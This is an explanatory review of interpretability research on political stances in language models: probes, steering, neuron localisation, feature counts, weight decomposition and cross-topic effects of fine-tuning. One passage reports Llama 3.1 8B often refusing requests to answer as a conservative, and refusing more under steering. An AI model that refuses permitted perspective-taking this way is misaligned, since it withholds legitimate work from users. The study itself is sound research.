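Three of the five rows show the expected shift. In the Obamacare row, the rightward push produced an argument against repeal that listed medical charities opposed to it. Tam classes this as a change of style, since the leftward version quotes a Democratic politician instead. In the Supreme Court row, both pushes had the opposite of the expected effect. The leftward push produced an attack on enlarging the Court, which is mainly a Democratic proposal, and the rightward push produced text that blamed Trump and then defended the legality of a larger Court. We can't tell how typical these rows are without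 a count over all 150 sentences and a comparison with equally strong pushes in random directions.

The push also affected some questions that don't mention politics. Asked what the American Dream means today, the model described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates about the mistreatment of people of colour when pushed left, and introduced an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour*, a conservative podcast, when pushed right. Its recommended places to live changed from Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle to cheaper cities such as Oklahoma City and Omaha, but its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with a direction that the model uses wherever its training text had a partisan slant, and is hard to explain by a filter that detects a list of political topics.

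### What remains after deletion

If the direction contained all of the model's lean, deleting it would leave neutral text. The deletion did produce a plain biographical line for Bernie Sanders and fairly neutral text for the minimum wage, but the other three completions still take a side. Tam describes the remaining lean on Obamacare and the Supreme Court as left-leaning, although calling a larger Court a disaster is mostly a Republican position. She notes that the Medicare completion sounds conservative. Her table doesn't include the unaltered model's completions, so it can't show how much of the lean the deletion removed.

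She offers three explanations, which may all be true. One is a bias spread through the weights, which she would expect to lean left because of the training text or the raters' preferences. That would explain a remaining lean to the left but not the conservative line on Medicare, so it can't be the full explanation. An off-centre zero point, as in the example of Democratic text at 1 and Republican text at 3, could also leave a lean on some topics, and Tam's results can't rule this out.

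Another explanation is that partisanship occupies several dimensions and the probe captured only the strongest. Tam's breakdown of the layer-18 activations into interpretable features supports this. Of the ten features that weighed most in predicting party, one responded to Republican complaints about the tax authority, immigration enforcement and censorship, and another to Democratic messages about voting rights. A code limited to 64 active features reached an AUC of 0.911 at that layer, compared with 0.935 for the full activations, and the gap closed by the last layer. Partisanship seems to be more spread out in the middle of the network than at the end.

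Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, give stronger evidence for several dimensions. They divided politics into four: economic equality against markets, global against national interests, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They used left-leaning and right-leaning statements, written by GPT-4o about 970 news headlines, to find a direction for each dimension in eight open models. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, one of their methods gave a correlation of 0.85 between the direction for economic equality, which they class as left, and the direction for authority, which they class as right. Pushing the model towards economic equality at that layer would therefore also push it towards authority. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. A single left–right probe did well on data like its training data but was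 less accurate on statements from other sources, where the probes for separate dimensions stayed accurate.

Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by steering a model along directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores and testing it on several tasks. The directions transferred well to detecting political bias in text but less well to simulating how people vote. If one direction controlled all political output, it should have transferred about equally well to both. Steering towards the liberal and conservative sides also had unequal effects, so the direction isn't a symmetric scale centred on the model's default.

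Tam's remaining explanation is that layers after 18 rebuild the signal. This is possible because deleting the direction at one layer removes a single score and leaves the rest of the activations in place. The words "Medicare for All" still affect thousands of other numbers, and a later head or neuron can compute the partisan association from them again. Researchers have observed this kind of compensation, called self-repair, in other language tasks. When they disabled one attention head, later heads made up for part of the lost effect. Self-repair remains a conjecture for the partisan direction, but it would be simple to check by applying a probe at each layer after the deletion to see whether the party signal returns, or by deleting the direction at every layer at once.

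Self-repair would also make the two accounts harder to compare. If one group of heads normally produces the lean and another replaces it only when the first is missing, deleting the first group would change little. The stance would then look widely distributed even though few heads produce it in normal use.

Later layers can also override a signal. In one example, Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B about the social impact of raising taxes on the rich to provide for the poor. They tracked the answer through the network with the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at each layer into the words they would produce if the network ended there. Without steering, the model tended towards "positive". When it was steered to the right, its later layers favoured "negative", but in the last two layers the leading word became "subject", which would begin a reply that the question is subjective.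 Hu and colleagues compare this to a guardrail.

This matches the filter account, in which a late step replaces an opinion with a non-answer. However, the researchers had introduced the negative opinion themselves, so the last layers were not suppressing the model's own view. The non-answer could also come from a conflict between the push and the model's usual answer. Disabling the last layers' contribution would help to decide between these explanations, but Hu and colleagues only observed those layers.

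### Can a probe find anything it looks for?

A probe trained on few enough examples can fit almost any labels. Frank's probes fitted 48 prompts perfectly even with shuffled labels, so a perfect score on the training examples is no evidence that the network treats politics specially.

On unseen prompts, probes trained on shuffled labels failed, while those trained on the true labels were 73% to 100% accurate, depending on the model. Holding out a whole topic is an even stricter test. If the training set includes some prompts about Tiananmen, the probe can recognise the others by words such as "square" or "1989". If it includes none, the probe has to rely on something that prompts about Tiananmen share with those about Tibet or Xinjiang.

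Frank's high scores on held-out topics also warrant some caution. Each test covered only two to eight prompts, and Frank chose which layer to report after seeing which scored best. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the best layer scored 99%, but the middle and later layers averaged 83%. For GLM-4, the figures were 95% and 79%. The choice of layer made little difference for most of the other models.

The studies of lawmakers and tweets have far more data. Kim and colleagues trained each probe on 276 lawmakers, using about 128 activations, and Tam had roughly 46 tweets for every activation. Overfitting alone is unlikely at this scale. The greater risk is that a probe detects something correlated with party rather than party itself. If tweets by one politician appear in both the training and the test data, the probe can score better by recognising that person's favourite phrases. Hu and colleagues'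 probes may have learned how GPT-4o writes when it plays a left-winger or a right-winger. Kim and colleagues' test on news outlets is the best protection against such shortcuts, since outlets share no names or voting records with lawmakers.

### Whose politics does the direction represent?

Even a sound probe may be detecting a model's information about other people's politics rather than the model's own stance. Kim and colleagues trained their probes while the model was preparing to speak as a named politician, and Tam trained hers while the model was reading politicians' tweets. Doing either task well requires information about how Democrats and Republicans talk. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, found a lot of this kind of information in models. They probed models for the opinions of 22 demographic groups, and the activations matched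 the groups' real answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own output did. They also found features in attention heads that respond to particular groups, and changing these features moved the output towards or away from a group's opinions.

Successful steering may therefore work by changing whom the model imitates. In Tam's completions, the steered model often stopped answering in its own voice and produced a newspaper column, a podcast introduction or a quotation. It attributed invented statements to real people on the side it was steered towards, such as the Republican congressman Mo Brooks on Medicare for All. A shift in the model's own opinion would more naturally produce a different argument in the same voice. The base version of the same Llama model similarly continued text about the Heritage Foundation in that organisation's voice.

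Another reason for doubt is that Kim and colleagues' probe readings don't match what the models wrote without steering. When asked for neutral overviews of policy issues, the models had average readings slightly to the conservative side of zero: 0.143 in Mistral, 0.054 in Llama and 0.048 in Vicuna. But in the steering experiment, all three wrote liberal-sounding texts when no steering was applied. (The paper gives the rating scale in opposite directions in two places, but the sample texts confirm that the ratings were liberal.) The mismatch may be due to the prompts, since the steering experiment made the models begin with "I believe that". It could also mean that zero on the probe isn't the political centre. Either way, the sign of a probe's reading can't serve as a measure of the model's default stance.

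A model's default political position is hard to measure. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) measured the positions of eight open models in 14 languages and found that they changed with the wording of the question, the answer format and, above all, the language. According to its conclusion, the statistical analysis does "not reveal a hidden internal ideology". The study examined answers, not activations, so it can't rule out a stable direction inside the models. But if the measured position depends this much on how the question is asked, we shouldn't expect a single probe reading to predict it.

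Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, or gave it no such instruction. In each condition, they computed a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis and measured where 9,493 common words fell on both. With no instruction, the two axes were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal instruction, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), and under the conservative instruction, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79).

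A left–right direction might mean that a model distinguishes liberal from conservative, or that it favours one over the other. Without an assigned persona, the model distinguishes the two but doesn't generally approve of either. A one-sentence instruction can make it favour one side by changing how the liberal–conservative axis relates to the approval axis. These relations also affect behaviour. When Kozlowski and colleagues pushed the model along one axis, the geometry of the current persona predicted the effect on its ratings along other axes better than the geometry of the opposite persona did. A direction extracted in one context may therefore have different effects in another, which makes it harder to find a single direction that controls all of a model's politics.

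Kozlowski and colleagues also found that the model leaned liberal when it was not assigned a political role. They trained probes for truth and for moral acceptability on uncontroversial examples, such as the genre of a film or lying to a supervisor about being ill, and then applied them to contested ones. With no instruction, one of the truth probes gave the typical liberal claim an 86% probability of being true. This rose to 98% when the model was instructed to take a liberal role and fell below 50% when it was instructed to take a conservative one. The truth results are hard to interpret because the contested claims concerned subjects such as climate change and election fraud, where one side may have the facts right. The moral results avoid this problem because they covered actions related to subjects such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. With no instruction, the probes classed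 nearly all of the liberal actions as acceptable. The model's answers showed a liberal tendency too. The lean appears in the model's judgments of particular claims and actions, even though its general idea of "liberal" is no closer to "good" than its idea of "conservative".

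## Do a few neurons hold a stance, or many?

Steering can't show how many parts of a network produce a political lean. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* makes the most direct attempt to count them. It proposes that there are "general" and "topic-specific" political neurons, and looks for them in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. Its method, PNLAC (Political Neuron Localization through Activation Contrasting), picked out about 5% of the feed-forward neurons in each model.

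### How PNLAC picks its neurons

The researchers first fine-tuned the models using about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. One question asks whether the criminal justice system treats Black people less fairly than white people. The left-leaning answer points to disparities in arrests and sentencing, and the right-leaning one says that each case should be judged on its own evidence. For each topic, the researchers trained one copy of the model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones, making twelve copies of each model.

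Both copies in a pair then process the same text, a question followed by an answer. The researchers record how strongly each neuron activates at every token of the answer, and score the neuron by the typical gap between the copies:

score = √( [(*r*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*r*₂ − *l*₂)² + ... + (*r*ₜ − *l*ₜ)²] / *t* )

Here *r* and *l* are the neuron's activations in the right-leaning and left-leaning copies, and *t* is the number of tokens. If the activations differ by 0.3 on one token and −0.4 on another, the neuron's score over those two tokens is √(0.25/2), or about 0.35. Because the differences are squared, the score measures how much the copies differ but not which copy has the higher activation.

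For each topic, the researchers listed the highest-scoring 5% of neurons. They called a neuron general if it was on all six lists, and topic-specific if it was on some but not all of them. General neurons made up about 4.35% of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65%. A topic-specific neuron can belong to more than one topic. For example, a neuron on only the crime, race and immigration lists counts as specific to each of those topics.

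The two shares add up to 5% because the researchers set the cutoff at 5%, so the total doesn't measure how much of a network is political. The overlap between the lists is more informative. About 87% of the neurons on each list appear on all the others. If the lists were random and independent, a given neuron would have one chance in 64 million of being on all six, and we would expect no general neurons.

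But the overlap may have little to do with politics. The score doesn't adjust for a neuron's usual range of activity, so neurons with large activations can rank highly after almost any fine-tuning. Comparing a copy trained on formal answers with one trained on casual answers might pick out many of the same neurons. Such a comparison would show how many of the general neurons are specifically political, but the researchers didn't report one.

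### Is 20,000 neurons a few?

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. The reported shares come to roughly 20,000 general neurons and 3,000 topic-specific ones for each topic. The general neurons alone would fill almost one and a half layers, and their output patterns contain about 82 million weights, around 1% of the model.

Whether this counts as localised depends on the comparison. The general neurons are a small minority, and the researchers found most of the political neurons in the topmost layers of all four models, so the effects of political fine-tuning are not spread evenly through the network. But 20,000 neurons are too many to inspect one by one or to describe as a switch. PNLAC also leaves out attention heads, which may matter because many of them carry information about ideology.

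### Moving a stance by copying activations

To test whether these neurons affect what a model writes, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. They ran a right-leaning copy of the model on a question, recorded the selected neurons' activations, and inserted them into the original model as it wrote its answer. The original model computed everything else itself. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each answer left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (1), and the model's score was the average of these labels.

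Before patching, the original models scored left of zero on nearly every topic. Llama 3.1 8B ranged from −0.21 on science to −0.78 on race and the economy. The only score above zero was 0.10, for Llama 3.2 3B on crime. These scores don't quite measure a default leaning, because the prompt told the models to write from "a leaning perspective" without naming a side, and GPT-4o-mini had no label for a balanced answer.

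Patching the general neurons moved the answers to the right across the six topics. Patching the neurons for a single topic clearly moved the answers on that topic, but the others only slightly. The researchers saw this pattern in all four models. They also tested the neurons on two public questionnaires, the Political Compass and the IDRlabs Ideologies Test, and concluded that the effects carry over to other datasets. They chart the shifts but give no numerical values.

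This is evidence that changing the selected neurons is enough to move a stance, but it doesn't show that the original stance depends on them. Suppose that neuron A contributes −0.8 to a model's political score, and that fine-tuning leaves it alone. Neuron B contributes 0 in the original model, 1 in the right-leaning copy and −1 in the left-leaning copy. PNLAC would score A at 0 and B at 2. Patching B from the right-leaning copy would move the original model from −0.8 to 0.2, even though A produces the entire original lean and deleting B from the original model would change nothing.

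The missing experiment is to silence the general neurons in the original model and see whether its left-leaning answers become more balanced. It would also help to copy these neurons' activations from the original model into a right-leaning copy. If that restored the left-leaning answers, the neurons would at least be a main route through which fine-tuning changed them.

Even the evidence for sufficiency has a weakness. Neurons in the last layers help choose the next word, so copying 20,000 of their activations at every token may copy much of the other model's answer along with its stance. The researchers don't describe a patching test with an equal number of other neurons from the same layers. They also seem to have taken the activations for each question from a copy fine-tuned on that question's topic. If so, the shift on all six topics doesn't prove that the neurons carry one general stance.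 Patching the race-trained copy's activations into answers about the economy would be a better test.

### Freezing the general neurons

If the general neurons spread a change of stance from one topic to others, freezing them during training should reduce that spread. The researchers tested this with a method they call InhibitFT. They fine-tuned each model on right-leaning answers about one topic while keeping the output weights of its general neurons fixed, then measured how far its stance moved on the other five topics. As a control, they froze randomly chosen neurons instead.

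The shift in this table is the root mean square of the five changes, on the scale from −1 to 1, averaged over the six training topics:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Reduction from freezing general neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 35% |
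| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 38% |

The paper reports a reduction of about 20% for every model. This appears to be a drop of 0.20 points on the scale, and the proportional reduction is larger. The exception is Llama 3.2 3B, whose reported 20.3% doesn't match the drop of 0.15 in the paper's results.

Freezing the general neurons reduced the shift in all 24 combinations of model and topic, while freezing random neurons usually made little difference. The direction of the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but individual results are noisy. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on race, freezing random neurons raised the shift from 0.52 to 0.72, a change as large as the average benefit of InhibitFT. The random control also doesn't show whether the effect is specific to politics. Most random neurons change little during fine-tuning, so freezing them has little effect on training.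 A stricter control would freeze neurons that change as much as the general neurons do, but during training on an unrelated subject.

About two-thirds of the cross-topic shift remained after freezing. That part must have passed through weights that training could still change, such as attention heads, other neurons and perhaps the general neurons' input weights. The general neurons are therefore only one of the routes by which a stance spreads.

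The researchers also varied the cutoff. In Llama 3.1 8B, raising it from 5% to 25% increased the average shift from 0.42 to 0.58, almost as high as with no freezing. This is surprising because a higher cutoff freezes all the neurons that a lower one does, plus others, so we would expect it to protect the other topics at least as well. The researchers attribute the result to a less precise separation between general and topic-specific neurons, but that doesn't explain why freezing the original 20,000 neurons no longer helped. Training may have compensated by changing other weights that affect many topics to produce the right-leaning answers. If so, the network can acquire the same general lean in several ways, as we would expect on the distributed account.

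### Top layers or middle layers?

PNLAC finds most political neurons near the end of the network, but steering tends to work best in the middle. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) steered the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B at each layer in turn, and layer 14 had the greatest effect on its political answers. In an older Llama model, steering attention heads after layer 21 had no effect on slant.

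These results are compatible because the methods measure different things. A change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer, so a late neuron can behave differently in the two copies even if fine-tuning did not change its weights. Late neurons also act shortly before the model outputs a word, and the two copies were trained to output different words. Both effects would raise PNLAC scores near the output. When steering is applied at layer 14, 17 more layers can build on the change. The middle layers may compute a political stance that the top layers then turn into words.

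Comparing weights instead of activations would help decide this. If fine-tuning mostly changed weights in the middle layers, PNLAC would be detecting the effects of those changes in later layers. Freezing equal numbers of high-scoring neurons in the middle and top layers would also show which group limits cross-topic shift more.

### Counting political features

Kabir and colleagues counted features rather than neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, a Google model of similar size. They argue that a model with more political features has greater "ideological depth". They gave both chat models statements that have a liberal and a conservative answer. When they told the models to answer as a conservative, Gemma mostly did, but Llama often refused, especially on socially contested subjects.

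Steering produced a similar difference. Kabir and colleagues could move Gemma's probability of giving a liberal answer between nearly 100% and 45%, but Llama's only between 96% and 80%. Stronger steering to the right made Llama refuse more often instead of giving more conservative answers.

To count features, Kabir and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features. On average, 7.3 times as many features fired on a political statement in Gemma as in Llama. This count includes every feature that fired, whatever it represented, though Kabir and colleagues call them all political features. They also counted features that responded more to one side's answers than to the other's. Depending on the measure, Gemma had 334 to 368 of these, roughly twice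 as many as Llama's 157 to 167.

Even this smaller gap may come from the autoencoders rather than the models. The number of features that fire depends on how researchers trained each autoencoder, and the one for Llama was trained on the base model, not the chat version used in the experiment. Two models are also too few to show whether the number of features explains the difference in steering or merely accompanies it.

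The explanation of the refusals is doubtful too. Kabir and colleagues suggest that Llama refuses because it lacks the political features it would need to argue as a conservative. Yet Tam's experiments drew fluent conservative text from Llama 3.1 8B, so the model has what it needs. It may instead have learned to refuse such requests during fine-tuning. Kabir and colleagues say in their abstract that deleting a core political feature shifted the "deep" model's reasoning across related topics and made the "shallow" one refuse more. That could be useful causal evidence, but they give no results for the experiment in the main text.

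The feature counts suggest that a political difference shows up in many features, but that few of them affect the output much. Kabir and colleagues measured how strongly 71 of Gemma's features could change the next word after "In my opinion,". At least three-quarters had almost no effect, while the strongest scored 0.88. Because that prompt is not political, the test measures a feature's general effect on the output, not its effect on a stance.

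### Splitting the weights themselves

Neurons may be the wrong unit to count, because one neuron can take part in several unrelated computations and one computation can use small parts of many neurons. PNLAC's 20,000 general neurons could therefore contain a few political mechanisms or thousands. Parameter decomposition, the method used in Goodfire's experiment on German, is meant to find mechanisms directly in the weights.

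In recent versions, a table of weights *W* becomes a sum of pieces that each read a direction *v* and write a direction *u*:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + ...

Each piece adds *u* to the output in proportion to how far the incoming activations point along *v*. There are endless ways to split the same table, just as 10 is both 3 + 7 and 4 + 6. Researchers therefore look for a split in which the model's output on each input depends on as few pieces as possible, so that they can remove the rest without changing that output.

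The first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, appeared in early 2025 and was hard to use. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input would need. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced these components with the simpler pieces above. They also trained a second, small network to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how important each piece is for a given input.

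During training, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey multiply each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. Training penalises changes in the model's output, which raises the importance of pieces the model needs. It also penalises high importance, which lowers the importance of the others. They tested this only on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, later adapted the method to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, they found pieces for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

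Random removal can miss pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. Political stances may well contain such pairs, since Tam found dozens of features pushing a partisan score in opposite directions. To avoid missing them, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, searched for the most damaging combination of removals and trained the decomposition to withstand it. They used this method, called VPD, to split a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, except for the tables that convert tokens to and from activations.

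About 10,000 of the resulting pieces were active, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. After the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces lowered this to 0.046, so the prediction depended heavily on them. Yet a simplified account with 14 pieces, including those two, failed completely when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging removals among the other pieces. For the same prediction after "< u", an account needed 162 pieces to withstand this search. If closing a bracket takes more than a hundred pieces in a tiny model, a handful of important neurons is unlikely to fully explain a political stance in a large one.

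The decomposition is also imperfect. When Bushnaq and colleagues randomly shrank the supposedly unnecessary pieces, the model performed only as well as the original had after about 27% of its training. Longer searches could still find removals that ruined its output, so some pieces the method classes as unimportant matter in certain combinations.

VPD has trouble with larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested it on one table of weights each in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. They gave a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth from another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The language model was right 20% of the time for VPD's pieces in Gemma and 22% in Qwen, compared with 62% and 57% for pieces found by their own method, ASPD. ASPD ties each piece to a feature in the activations,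 and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own table instead of the whole model's.

Cao and colleagues also used ASPD to decompose all 72 tables of GPT-2 small. They have decomposed only one table of an 8-billion-weight model, so there is not yet a complete inventory of the pieces in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

None of these papers reports a test on a political or philosophical stance. The closest example comes from Cao and colleagues, who found a piece of GPT-2 small that responds to news organisations such as NBC, ABC and Fox and feeds into another piece for news in general. Both pieces carry information about a topic and don't favour any side.

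Parameter decomposition could still test the distributed account more directly than PNLAC does. Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing each step of fine-tuning as a mix of strengthening, weakening or modifying existing pieces and adding new ones. Applying this to a model fine-tuned on right-leaning answers about race would show whether training had strengthened many small existing pieces or built a compact new mechanism. Cao and colleagues suggest a similar comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but both groups leave this to future work.

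### The best place to edit

Even if researchers located a stance precisely, that might not be the best place to change it. In the invented network, one subtraction at a single layer reversed an answer that 1,000 neurons had produced together. Self-repair could also hide the effect of deleting weights that do store a stance.

An edit made using VPD is a small test of how much it helps to know where a behavior is located in the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in one table of weights that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They rewrote the output direction of one piece so that the model would finish every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, but it also had some effect on other text.

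Bushnaq and colleagues compared their manual edit with ordinary fine-tuning of the same table, using a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Trained on 947 examples, the adapter produced the surprised face with less disturbance to other text than the manual edit did, even though they had chosen a task that seemed to suit their method. Trained on only 10 examples, it disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed text elsewhere more.

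The adapter benefited from some knowledge of the location, because Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to the table that contained the emoticon pieces and used one of those pieces to select the training examples. The comparison suggests that locating a mechanism can narrow down where to intervene without revealing the best change to make. But the manual edit was the first technique they tried, and a better one might match the adapter's results.

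## Why does fine-tuning on one subject shift views on others?

In the experiments with political neurons, training a model on right-leaning answers about one subject also changed its answers on the other five. This bears on the dispute between the two accounts because a filter that works from a list of topics should affect only those topics, while a change to parts of the network that many opinions share should affect all of those opinions.

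The prediction doesn't always hold, because a filter can respond to a broad category. The Qwen model that learned to censor from 30 examples about Taiwan also censored some questions on other subjects sensitive in China. Spread within one category of forbidden topics is therefore weak evidence against a filter. Spread from tax policy to cultural taste or personal relationships is much stronger, since no plausible censor would list those topics.

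### Partisan answers and sports teams

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this effect in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions, on the same six subjects as the neuron experiments. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on one side's answers about a single subject, after removing any question that touched on the other five. GPT-4 labelled the fine-tuned models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1). Both models moved towards the side they were trained on, on that subject and most of the others. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race.

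Fine-tuning shifted views on other subjects with very little data. In Llama, 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality brought the scores on the economy and race close to −1, and 100 right-leaning answers moved both well to the right. On immigration, where the model started out roughly neutral, 100 left-leaning answers moved the score to about −0.7, but 100 right-leaning answers had almost no effect. Views still shifted when partisan answers made up only 2% of the training data.

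These answers were deliberately partisan, though, and the test prompt asked for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology". As in the neuron experiments, the scores therefore don't quite measure a default leaning. A model that has just learned to write like a conservative on one subject may simply keep doing so when it has to pick a side on another.

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used training examples with no political content. He trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, with just under 100 examples each. He expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. He then asked both copies and the original model to rate, from 0 to 9, their support for things such as gay marriage,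 abortion and the Republican Party.

The answers changed a lot, but not in the way Terry expected. The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both new copies spread their answers much more widely, and their answers resembled each other. Both copies' answers shifted toward support for gun rights, a conservative position, and for abortion, a liberal one. When Terry asked a copy to explain why it had rated its support for gay marriage at 1, it sometimes defended the rating and sometimes replied that the number should have been 9.

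Terry suggests that fine-tuning may have taught the copies to express opinions of any kind, which the original model usually denies having, or may have made them less coherent. Either would change political answers without changing a political stance. So a shift on other subjects supports the distributed account only if it has a consistent direction and training on the opposite side reverses it.

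### Economics training that changes answers about crime

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, met both conditions. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train copies of GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 examples each. Their main data set had 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose. For a question about the best tax base, the right-leaning answer is consumption, because taxes on capital discourage investment, and the left-leaning answer is capital and wealth, because they are concentrated among the rich. Keyword filters and manual checks kept other subjects out.

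To measure a shift, they had GPT-4.1 itself score each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and averaged the scores over repeated answers to the same question. The shift is

Δ = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model

If the original model averages 0.55 on a question and the fine-tuned one averages 0.25, then Δ is −0.30, a move to the right. Graham and colleagues averaged Δ over the questions in each of ten categories that were absent from the training data. They counted a category as shifted if the 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

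All ten categories shifted, to the right after right-leaning training and to the left after left-leaning training. The table also shows what happened when they put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, without any fine-tuning:

| Category | Right-leaning training | Right-leaning examples in prompt | Left-leaning training | Left-leaning examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
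| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Science and technology | −0.21 | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Moral foundations | −0.17 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| History before 1900 | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Health and medicine | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Education | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.17 |
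| Personal relationships | −0.15 | −0.04 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |

Other training subjects had similar effects. Copies trained on 62 practical business questions, such as how to set prices or forecast revenue, shifted about three-quarters as far as the economics models. Fifty answers to workplace questions produced about 90% of the leftward shift, but those answers were not politically neutral. One treats a high rate of women leaving a company as a "systemic issue", and another advises against requiring staff to return to the office. Other copies were trained to prefer country to hip-hop or the reverse. The copy that preferred country moved right in all ten categories, about as far as the right-trained economics model. However, its training answers were written to sound like a conservative, working-class American, so they contained more clues to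 a political identity than the subject of music suggests.

Graham and colleagues also asked the economics models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road or stir a pot. The original model chose "right" over "left" 44.5% of the time. This rose to 49.0% after right-leaning training and fell to 36.1% after left-leaning training. Choices between east and west didn't change. These questions aren't political, so training seems to have affected something tied to the words "left" and "right" themselves. A similar check on a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, found almost no effect.

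### How well the result holds up

As a negative control, Graham and colleagues asked the models 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The economics models' scores barely changed, so the judge does not find a political shift in every fine-tuned model. Traits other than ideology may still have changed, because an answer about jigsaws could become blunter or more opinionated without changing its left–right score.

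GPT-4.1 was both the model under test and the judge, so Graham and colleagues repeated the test without a judge. They gave the models 159 questions, each with one right-leaning and one left-leaning option, and counted the letters the models chose. The left-trained economics model chose the left-leaning option 84% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the right-trained one 23%. The gap appeared in every category.

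The researchers also gave the models 1,506 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. The original model's answers were closer to the Democrats' by 0.047 on a similarity scale. Right-leaning economics training reduced this gap to 0.008, and left-leaning training increased it to 0.072. The size of the shift varied by topic. The two trained models differed by 0.24 on the 2020 survey about guns, but by only 0.01 on the survey about race. Parts shared between economics and race would lead us to expect a larger difference on race.

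The replication on Gemma 3 12B is much weaker than the main result. In the judge's scores, left-leaning economics training moved Gemma by +0.087 and right-leaning training by −0.039, but balanced economics training moved it by −0.060, further to the right than the right-leaning data did. These scores therefore don't show that the conservative content of the examples moved Gemma to the right. The forced-choice test gave the expected order. Gemma originally chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time, and this fell to 32% after balanced training and to 21% after right-leaning training.

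### What five examples in a prompt can show

The comparison with prompting is the study's most informative evidence about the mechanism. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so five left-leaning answers about economics in the prompt can make the original model lean left on healthcare only if the weights already link the two subjects. Fine-tuning could shift views on other subjects by strengthening such links, without creating new ones.

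Each prompt contained five questions and answers from the training data and an instruction to keep the same style, perspective and values "across all topics". Graham and colleagues included this instruction to test their claim more strictly, because the prompted model shifted less without it. On new economics questions, prompting shifted the model by −0.22 and +0.22, almost as much as fine-tuning, which shifted it by −0.23 and +0.26.

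On other subjects, the left-leaning examples produced an average shift of +0.15 across the ten categories in the table, about three-quarters of what training achieved, while the right-leaning examples produced −0.01. Graham and colleagues' conclusion that examples in a prompt indicate the direction in which fine-tuning will generalise therefore holds only for the left-leaning economics data. In criminal justice, where right-leaning training had its largest effect, the right-leaning examples moved the model to the left. Repeating the test with five different random selections of examples gave the same pattern.

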